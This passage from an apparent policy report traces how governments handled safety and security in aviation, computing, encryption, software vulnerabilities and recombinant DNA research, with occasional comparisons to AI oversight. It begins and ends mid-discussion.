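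Accident investigations find problems only after an accident. To find them earlier, the FAA needed people to report their own mistakes, so it stopped punishing most honest errors and reserved legal action for recklessness and refusal to cooperate. In 2017 a crew reported that it had landed on a taxiway by mistake because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights and the crew could see only the taxiway lights. By 2018 the shared database held information from operators responsible for 99% of American commercial airline flying. Airlines had good reason to contribute, because a crash at one airline frightens passengers of every airline, and the programme kept their data confidential.

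The later numerical goals were much less demanding. For 2018, the government's target was at most 6.2 deaths per 100 million people on board, and the actual figure was 0.1, according to the Department of Transportation's *Reduce Aviation Fatalities*. A limit about sixty times the actual death rate gives little incentive to improve safety.

Collecting data is not enough either. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Air Freight News reported that the NTSB had counted more than 15,000 incidents there since 2021 in which airliners and helicopters came close together, and that lawmakers from both parties asked why the FAA had not acted on them. The FAA was badly placed to judge this hazard because it runs air traffic control as well as regulating safety. The NTSB does not run air traffic control,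 so it was free to criticise the FAA. A year after the collision, the FAA moved safety management from five separate divisions into one office, which may help if the problem was that nobody had put the reports together.

### ValuJet and the dual mandate

On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. A maintenance contractor had loaded old oxygen generators that were labeled as empty and had no safety caps. These generators get hot enough to start a fire when they go off. The cargo hold had no smoke detector or fire extinguisher. The NTSB had asked the FAA to require such equipment after a fire in 1988, but the FAA had declined because of the cost.

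ValuJet was a new low-fare airline that had grown from two aircraft to about fifty in under three years. In February 1996 FAA staff suggested recertifying it, but the agency did not. Immediately after the crash, Secretary of Transportation Federico Peña assured the public that the airline was safe. ValuJet stopped flying five weeks later, after FAA inspectors found serious deficiencies. Critics thought the FAA had protected a success of airline deregulation, and Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's only primary mission.

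Congress changed the FAA's charter that October, in a section entitled "Elimination of dual mandate". The law made safety the agency's first priority, but it was a much smaller step than the 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission. No part of the FAA moved elsewhere, and the agency still has a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address a public perception that the agency's duties conflicted.

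The old wording probably did not cause the crash. Even a regulator with no duty to promote aviation has to weigh the cost of smoke detectors against the lives they might save, and the FAA had few inspectors for an airline growing that fast. The most useful change came in 1998, when the FAA required detectors and extinguishers in such holds. Independent investigators had identified the need a decade earlier, but the agency acted only after 110 people died in the crash.

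### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it has long relied on delegated certification, in which a company's own staff do safety checks on the regulator's behalf. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the company, and they dealt with the agency directly. Since 2009 Boeing has had its own authorised unit, whose members it chose and managed. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, overseen by an FAA office of roughly 45 people.

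The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing wanted it to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need new simulator training, and had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was required. But the new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was pitched too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software would push the nose down repeatedly.

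Boeing classed an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as a major failure, because its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. This classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, since only catastrophic failures have to meet the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single causes. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this test but did not tell the agency.

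Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). False sensor readings had triggered MCAS on both flights. Between the crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, assuming about 4,800 aircraft and 45 years. Even if every aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, a failure at the limit of one in a billion flight hours would be expected less than once in that time. The FAA relied on a notice reminding pilots what to do and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

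The Democratic majority's staff investigated the 737 MAX accidents for 18 months. Their report blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but other evidence supports its main points. The NTSB had criticised the assumptions about pilots in 2019, and in 2021 Boeing admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

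Delegation can still be sensible, because the company's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. But at Boeing, the people with a duty to the FAA depended on the company for their pay and promotion, and the FAA had no good way to discover what Boeing's staff left out. Outside auditors of AI companies would face the same conflict of interest if the companies chose and paid them.

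Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. In its 2024 guidance on the one-in-a-billion target, the agency therefore tells applicants to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly.

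The MAX 10, which the FAA approved on October 20, 2026, is the first airliner to go through the Act's full requirements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Boeing had to add a system that deals with false readings from the sensors involved in the two crashes. Existing MAX aircraft must have it by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash. Other regulators now do more of their own checking. Canada is expected to finish its approval within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

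After the crashes, the FAA also withdrew Boeing's delegated authority to issue the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery. The agency took over this final check for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA inspectors were thus issuing the certificates when Boeing delivered a MAX 9 to Alaska Airlines in 2023 without the bolts meant to hold a door plug in place. The plug blew out in flight in January 2024. The inspectors could not see that bolts were missing behind a cabin wall, so taking over certification had done little to address faults in the factory. Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* reports that the FAA then capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Because a cap on output directly affects a manufacturer's revenue, it gave Boeing a reason to fix its factory.

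In September 2025 the agency began to return the final check to Boeing, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. Over eight months, findings about production quality were similar in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, and Boeing got the task back in full on July 20, 2026, according to the FAA (2026). Comparing the two was a good idea and unusual for a regulator. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, so the result may not hold once the FAA watches less closely. The result also concerns individual aircraft, as Airways pointed out, so it doesn't show how well Boeing's staff would judge a future design feature like MCAS. The FAA continues to inspect the factories. In November 2026 Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line,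 according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

### Britain sells the Nene

When governments helped aircraft companies find customers, national security was at stake as well as safety. In 1946 Britain led the world in jet engines and badly needed export earnings. The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force* reports that the Soviet Union had captured German jet engines, but these wore out quickly and lacked the thrust for the next generation of fighters. Soviet engineers therefore suggested buying the Rolls-Royce Nene, and the British government agreed to the sale.

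Accounts differ on how many Nene engines the sale involved, though the number hardly mattered for copying them. The best-supported figure is 25. The Minister of Supply, George Strauss, told Parliament that the government had permitted the sale of 10 in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947, according to Hansard (1948), the official parliamentary record. He gave a total of 55 jet engines, which he broke down as 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents, a smaller Rolls-Royce engine (Hansard, 1951). Popular histories often give 40 Nenes, and a later minister gave 35 in remarks reported by FlightGlobal, but 35 Nenes would bring the total to 65 engines.

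Soviet engineers copied the Nene. By the later minister's account, Britain led by about five years in 1946, a MiG-15 prototype with a Nene was ready by July 1948, and the fighter, with an almost exact copy of the engine, had reached Soviet squadrons by October 1949. In November 1950 MiG-15s appeared over Korea, where they outclassed most of the aircraft that the United States and its allies had. The Soviet Union would have built a good jet engine eventually, but one estimate quoted in Parliament was that the sale shortened Britain's lead by about two years, which was enough to matter in a war that began in 1950.

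The government defended the sale by saying that the Nene was no longer on the secret list. A junior minister explained in Hansard (1948) that the engine had moved to the "Open" list "in the normal way" once its development was far enough along, and that refusing a licence would have gone against the general export policy of the time. Officials seem to have treated the sale as a routine question of classification, when they needed to ask how much time the engine would save this particular buyer. Rolls-Royce received the payment, while the harm fell largely on allied pilots in Korea, so the company could not have been expected to weigh that harm.

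A government can also restrain an exporter by setting conditions on a sale instead of refusing it. In 1972 General Electric wanted to build an airliner engine with the French company SNECMA, using the core of an engine designed for the American B-1 bomber. The Nixon administration refused the export licence. It relented the next year, after General Electric agreed to build the core in the United States and ship it to France as a finished unit, keeping the design from SNECMA. That engine, the CFM56, later powered most of the 737s built before the MAX. The compromise depended on France being an ally that would honour the terms, because a finished engine can still be taken apart, as Soviet engineers did with the Nenes in Allen and Chan's warning example.

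## Computing and cyber security: public research money and late attention to safety

The US government paid for most of the country's early digital computers. In the 1950s the Air Force funded SAGE, a computer system to warn of Soviet bombers. Its engineers pioneered a new kind of memory and machines that could respond to events as they happened, and computer makers soon adopted both. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), federally funded research also contributed to databases, computers that many people could use at once, and the graphical screens of personal computers.

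Universities depended most on this money. Federal agencies provided about 70% of their computer science research funding from 1973 into the 1990s, and the number of doctorates awarded each year rose from 19 in 1966 to more than 900 in 1995. Nobody knows how much of this research companies would have done anyway, and the National Research Council thought the benefits were difficult or even impossible to quantify. But the early history of AI offers a clue. IBM and AT&T started small AI programmes in the 1950s but scaled them back when it seemed that basic research might not pay off for more than a decade, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, kept funding the field.

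### From ARPANET to the commercial internet

In 1969 the same agency connected the first computers of ARPANET, a network for universities and laboratories. It used packet switching, in which the sender's computer cuts a message into small pieces that travel separately, so many users can share one line. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a larger network, NSFNET, in 1986 to connect researchers to supercomputer centres. NSF chose the communication rules developed for ARPANET, although many experts expected a rival international standard to win. By NSF's count, NSFNET connected about 2,000 computers in 1986 and more than 2 million by 1993.

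The first lines soon became congested. In 1987 NSF held a competition for a faster backbone and chose Merit Network, a Michigan non-profit, with IBM, MCI and the State of Michigan as partners. The new backbone was running eight months later and linked 13 sites, according to Merit Network's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019). NSF kept ordinary commercial traffic off the backbone, which left a market for private networks. In 1993 it invited bids for a new structure in which commercial networks would carry the traffic and connect at exchange points. NSF retired the backbone in 1995, explaining that its services ["can now be acquired in the commercial sector"](<>).

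This worked very well as industrial policy, but NSF kept no authority over the security of what companies built next. Anyone could write a browser, whereas nobody could enter the reactor business without permission from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had controlled the fuel. Military buyers once had more influence. They bought nearly all the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1962, but only about 37% by value in 1968, and their share kept falling.

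The Pentagon tried to use its remaining purchasing power to improve computer security. In 1983 it published a set of security grades for computer systems, and the National Security Agency (NSA) tested products against them. Testing could take years, and products were often out of date by the time it finished. Digital Equipment Corporation built an operating system for the highest grade but cancelled it in 1990, partly because too few customers wanted it.

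Other pressures were weak too. Software licences disclaimed responsibility for damage, and courts mostly upheld them. Aircraft makers had asked for regulation in the 1920s because crashes scared off customers, but a break-in at one company rarely stopped another from buying the same software. Security had not been a priority for the internet's designers either. David Clark, who led work on its protocols in the 1980s, later published a ranked list of the design goals that did not include resisting malicious users, though surviving the loss of part of the network was near the top.

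### The encryption dispute

Encryption was the exception. The government did control this security feature, and used that control to keep exported products weak. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits (bits), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 officials readily approved mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits.

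In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could test about 90 billion keys a second. It was built for 56-bit keys, but its speed shows how much key length matters:

| Key length | Where it was used | Time to try every key at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Exported software | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | The US government standard since 1977 | 9 days |
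| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | About 400,000 years |
| 128 bits | Browsers sold within the United States | About 100 billion billion years |

The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993 as a way to give Americans strong encryption while preserving wiretaps. It worked like this:

1. The factory gave each chip its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held half of it.
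2. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a new temporary key.
3. The chip locked a copy of the temporary key with its permanent key and sent this along with the call.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves of the permanent key, unlock the temporary one and listen.

The security agencies had a reasonable case. The NSA knew that export limits would not stop a determined foreign government, but most people use whatever security comes with a product, so weak defaults kept much foreign traffic readable. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, argued that wiretaps were essential against organised crime and terrorism. Both agencies worried about losing access they already had.

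Software companies replied that foreign rivals would sell the strong encryption that American companies could not. It was already available abroad, including in PGP, a free program released in 1991. Few foreign customers would want a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. Clipper was also voluntary, so careful criminals could avoid it, and the scheme made little sense unless the government eventually banned the alternatives. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could fake the part of the transmission that police needed to decrypt it, while keeping the strong encryption. The government bought most of the few Clipper telephones sold.

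In 1996 a National Research Council committee that included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Later that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, but companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining limits, letting companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review.

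Much of the harm from the old policy fell on ordinary users. Netscape had to produce a 128-bit browser for Americans and a 40-bit one for everyone else, and many Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to download. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that about a quarter of encrypted web servers, including the NSA's public website, still accepted the old export-grade keys. An attacker could trick some modern browsers into using such a key, then break the key with about $100 of rented computing.

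The benefit to police is harder to judge. Federal courts began collecting figures on encryption in wiretaps in 2001, and no jurisdiction reported that encryption had kept police from understanding what they intercepted until 2012. These figures leave out wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption to make them useless. Investigators complained more as phones and messaging services adopted encryption by default. But after Chinese state hackers broke into American telephone companies in 2024, federal cyber officials advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which prevents even the company carrying the messages from reading them.

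### Flaws kept for espionage

The NSA has two conflicting jobs, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did. It breaks into foreign computers and protects American government ones, and the two sets of computers often run the same software. When its staff find an unknown flaw in Windows, they can tell Microsoft, which protects everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying.

The NSA kept secret a flaw in the way Windows computers share files so that it could use the flaw for spying. It built a tool called EternalBlue, reportedly used it for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12 the WannaCry program used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment.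 The attack disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

Hospitals that had installed Microsoft's patch were safe from EternalBlue, so the NSA does not deserve all the blame. But many more computers would have had the patch if there had been years of warning instead of two months.

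The government already had a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then say whether they want to disclose the flaw or keep it secret, and a board from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments decides. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence. Each year, it must reconsider any flaw it has kept secret.

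The value of keeping a software flaw secret depends heavily on how likely others are to find it. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 such flaws estimated that outsiders publicly disclose 5.7% of them within a year. Researchers at Harvard estimated that 15% to 20% are rediscovered each year. If these rates held for five years, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw would be about 25% at 5.7% a year and 56% at 15%. Neither estimate includes theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. AI is probably raising the odds of rediscovery, and a secret flaw is worth less if rivals' models will soon find it too. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argued in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it, so whoever achieves this first has a large but temporary advantage.

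The process is better than leaving the decision to the NSA alone, but it is hard for outsiders to check. It is a policy rather than a law, and agencies can exempt flaws they learned about under confidentiality agreements. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that percentage gives equal weight to an obscure bug and one in every copy of Windows.

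### From the Morris worm to CISA

The first public body for internet emergencies followed an accident. On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer far more often than he had intended. It slowed an estimated 6,000 machines to a crawl, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Administrators had no central place to report problems or get a fix. Within weeks DARPA funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of flaws and published warnings but could not make anyone act on them.

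Most of its federal successors had the same limitation. In 2018 Congress turned an office of the Department of Homeland Security into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw by a deadline. It mainly offers advice, testing and warnings to the power companies, hospitals and water utilities that run most critical infrastructure. A 2022 law will require such operators to report serious attacks, but CISA was still finalising the rule in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

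By then the agency had lost about a third of its staff. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traced the cuts partly to President Trump's anger at its first director, Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The administration then changed course:

| Date | CISA's staffing |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The administration proposes going from about 3,732 funded positions to 2,649 |
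| January 2026 | At least 998 people have left or been transferred; the acting director says "we have the staff that we need" |
| March 2026 | A new acting director, Nick Andersen, plans more than 300 hires |
| June 2026 | The Homeland Security secretary calls CISA "about half-staffed" and promises to refill about 600 jobs |
| September 2026 | About 250 recruits are waiting for security clearances |

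The first row comes from Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025), the second from Cybersecurity Dive, and the last two from Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. The March plan appears in an August letter from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), in which House Democrats asked Congress's auditors to study the effect of the cuts. They also pointed out that the administration's 2027 budget would eliminate nearly 900 more positions, which is hard to reconcile with the hiring.

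The cuts came at a bad time. CISA was not among the agencies that first received Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model with unusual hacking ability, and it had not replaced its chief AI officer. Axios reported that a draft of the June 2026 order on such models gave CISA a supporting role in a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. Morale has since improved under Andersen, but in November the agency still had no permanent director or nominee, according to *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026). Without a Senate-confirmed leader, CISA is likely to have less influence in disputes with other agencies.

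### Strong in attack, weak in defence

Allen and Chan concluded in 2017 that the United States led the world in cyber capability but had failed to protect itself. In 2015, for example, the government had disclosed that hackers took personnel and background-check records on about 22 million people. After the study appeared, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software and entered at least nine federal agencies. A private security company discovered the breach in December 2020, after the government's detection system had missed it for months.

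Danzig attributes the neglect of cyber security to how the military is organised. The Army concentrates on land, the Navy on the sea and the Air Force on the air, but no service concentrates on cyber, so cyber loses out in budgets and promotions. This probably explains some of the neglect inside the Pentagon, but it explains less about hospitals and utilities, whose security the military does not run.

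"Failed" may be too strong without a comparison to other countries. The United States has more valuable targets than most, and WannaCry hit Britain harder than it hit the United States. The case also gives little support to Allen and Chan's lesson that safety improves once government creates a body with money, talent and authority. CISA's predecessors never had much authority over private companies, and some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts.

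One of the clearest improvements came from companies that could change defaults for everyone. In 2015 a non-profit backed by Mozilla and others began giving websites free encryption certificates, and from 2018 Google's Chrome browser marked unencrypted sites as "not secure". The share of pages loaded in Chrome that were encrypted rose from roughly half to more than nine in ten within a few years. A small water utility with twenty-year-old control equipment gets no such help, because nobody can update its machines remotely and it may have no security specialist.

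## Biotechnology: voluntary restraint and rules tied to research grants

Genetic engineering's own scientists raised the alarm before any accident, whereas the internet spread for years before its security got much attention. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. They could put a gene from an animal or a virus into a bacterium, which would copy the gene each time it divided. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected people.

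In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they lacked in nature, and putting DNA from animal viruses into them. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to write guidelines. Nobody could enforce the pause, but no violation came to light. The pause was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and they expected a conference seven months later to end it.

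### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as contentious and grueling. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions. Late in the meeting, lawyers explained who might have to pay if a laboratory worker fell ill, which made some of the audience more willing to accept rules.

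*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. For biological containment, Sydney Brenner, a British geneticist, proposed using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that an escape through human error would do little harm. The statement recommended postponing a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous organisms.

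NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Experiments with genes that *E. coli* could already pick up in nature needed only ordinary precautions. Experiments with genes from monkeys or people, which were more likely to carry a virus that infects humans, needed the strictest laboratories or the most thoroughly tested weakened bacteria. NIH set a numerical safety goal for one grade of weakened bacteria. No more than one in 100 million could survive or pass on the inserted DNA under specified conditions. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, took more than a year to produce a strain that qualified.

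The guidelines were not law, but institutions had to follow them as a condition of their NIH grants and set up committees to review experiments locally. A university that ignored them could lose its funding for the whole field, so its administrators and other biologists had a reason to watch careless colleagues. NIH used this power against Martin Cline of the University of California, who lost research grants after putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

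NIH both promoted the research and policed it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with reactors. But the new evidence was mostly reassuring. In 1977 specialists in gut bacteria concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes. NIH researchers then tested a feared case by giving mice bacteria that carried DNA from a mouse tumour virus. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH loosened the rules in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Even so, in 1982 NIH's advisory committee turned down a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary.

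Because the guidelines were only conditions on grants, NIH could revise them without asking Congress. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, and none passed. A statute would have applied to everyone, but it might have made rules based on the fears of 1977 harder to change.

### Why companies mostly went along

The guidelines did not bind a company that took no NIH money. Most of the early biotechnology companies followed them anyway, or told NIH that they did. They had several reasons:

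- Congress might revive its bills if a company caused a scandal.
- A court could treat the guidelines as the normal standard of care, so a company that ignored them would be in trouble if someone fell ill.
- Many company scientists came from universities or still worked there, and knew the rules already.
- Some towns made the guidelines compulsory. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so in 1977 for every laboratory in the city.

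NIH also made compliance easier by letting companies register their projects voluntarily, with protection for trade secrets. Eli Lilly asked for NIH's permission before growing insulin-making bacteria in batches above the guidelines' ten-litre limit, though no law required it to. AI companies, which reached their own voluntary accord in 2026, also face lawsuits and the threat of legislation, but few of their researchers depend on federal grants.

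The restrictions could still affect who won a commercial race. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England that met the strictest containment standard. The experiment failed because rat insulin DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech, a two-year-old company, and its academic partners succeeded first. They built the insulin gene from chemicals, a legitimate and probably safer method that the guidelines restricted much less than the use of natural human DNA.

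NIH had no right to inspect companies and no grants to withdraw from them, so nobody can say how well the companies complied. The guidelines, first issued in 1976, also did not cover work on natural pathogens without recombinant DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to close this gap with a policy covering all laboratory biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. The policy would apply to any institution that receives NIH funding, even for projects NIH doesn't fund. NIH also asks the public how to encourage voluntary compliance by those it doesn't fund.

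### The case against Asilomar

Critics see Asilomar as an industry regulating itself. An account published by McGowan describes its organisers as trying to calm public fears and advertise scientists' ability to police themselves, and calls the resulting oversight "light-touch". The people who chose the rules also wanted to do the experiments. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which left laboratory safety, the problem biologists felt best able to solve. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. Some of them soon had money at stake. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded Genentech two months before the NIH guidelines came out.

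Defenders reply that nobody else understood the technology well enough in 1974 to act, and that these scientists delayed their own work over a danger nobody had yet observed. Journalists attended the meeting, and NIH then took over the decisions, held public hearings and later added more non-scientists to its advisory committee. No epidemic is known to have come from an ordinary recombinant DNA experiment in the half century since.

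That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared and might have gone well under looser rules too. The stronger defence is that NIH started with strict rules and loosened them as test results came in. If the results had been bad, NIH could have kept the rules strict, though it is harder to know whether it would have. Berg doubted that the meeting could be repeated. He wrote in 2008 that most of the researchers in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, which was no longer true once so many had commercial ties.

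### Existing agencies for new products

By the early 1980s companies wanted to sell engineered organisms and release them outdoors, which the NIH committee was not designed to oversee. In 1984 a federal judge stopped a University of California field test of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, because NIH had approved it without properly studying the environmental effects. The White House responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, under which existing agencies would apply existing laws. They would judge a product by what it was and how people would use it, rather than by whether it was engineered.

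| Product | Agency | How existing law classes it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine made by engineered bacteria | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Drug |
| Engineered crop | Department of Agriculture | Possible plant pest |
| Crop that makes its own insecticide | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for the insecticide | Pesticide |
| Engineered microbe for industrial use | EPA | New chemical substance |
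| Engineered animal | FDA | Animal containing a new drug |

The arrangement was quick to set up and used expertise that the agencies already had. The FDA had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982 after about five months, because it knew how to evaluate insulin. Companies also avoided a new regulator solely for genetic engineering, which might have treated every product as suspect.

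The lower rows of the table show the drawbacks of this approach. The Department of Agriculture could regulate most early engineered crops because scientists had used a plant-infecting bacterium to insert the new genes. It lost this authority when scientists turned to other methods, even though the plants could be just as risky or as safe as before. In 2016 the department concluded that it had no authority over a mushroom that scientists had edited to resist browning. By contrast, a fast-growing salmon spent about twenty years in the FDA's animal-drug process before the agency approved it in 2015.

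Divided responsibility also caused trouble. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink maize for animal feed but not for people, because its insecticide might cause allergies. Farmers and mills did not keep it separate from maize meant for people, and in 2000 it was found in taco shells. Hundreds of products were recalled, though later tests did not confirm any allergic reactions. A similar framework for AI would work well for a diagnostic tool, which the FDA can treat as a medical device. It would work less well for a general-purpose model that drafts letters, writes code and answers questions on virology, because no single agency's law was written to cover such a model.

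### Giving up germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited military biological research to defence. The United States had worked on these weapons for more than 25 years, and trials in the Pacific had suggested that they could kill people over very large areas.

The effectiveness of germ weapons was part of the argument for giving them up. Few countries can afford nuclear weapons, which favours a rich country that already has them. Germ weapons are much cheaper, so a poor country could use them to threaten as many people. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, warned that American research would show others how to make them. The United States also gave up little, since its nuclear arsenal already deterred attack. Nixon added that the effects of germ weapons were unpredictable and hard to control. The Hoover Institution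 (2025) warns that this last reason could weaken if genetic differences let an attacker target one person or group and spare others.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

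The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its secret programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments began to learn the scale of the programme from defectors in 1989.

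Inspections might have helped, but the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. The treaty therefore relied on compliance that nobody could check, whereas the earlier American renunciation of biological weapons could make sense even if other countries cheated.

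### Who decides which pathogen research is too dangerous

The 1976 guidelines covered organisms that might accidentally turn out to be dangerous. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams announced that they had deliberately made H5N1 bird flu able to spread between mammals through the air. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus could escape or that someone could copy the work to make a weapon. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that researchers in the field halted such experiments for about a year and that the government issued new rules in February 2013.

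People call such experiments gain-of-function research, but the term covers any work that gives an organism a new trait, and most of that work is harmless. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the risky experiments had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. It also found that experts broadly agreed on the dangers, but not on how far the experiments had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

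In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible. The first Trump administration ended the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest proposals. Klotz and Koblentz thought the panel's principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

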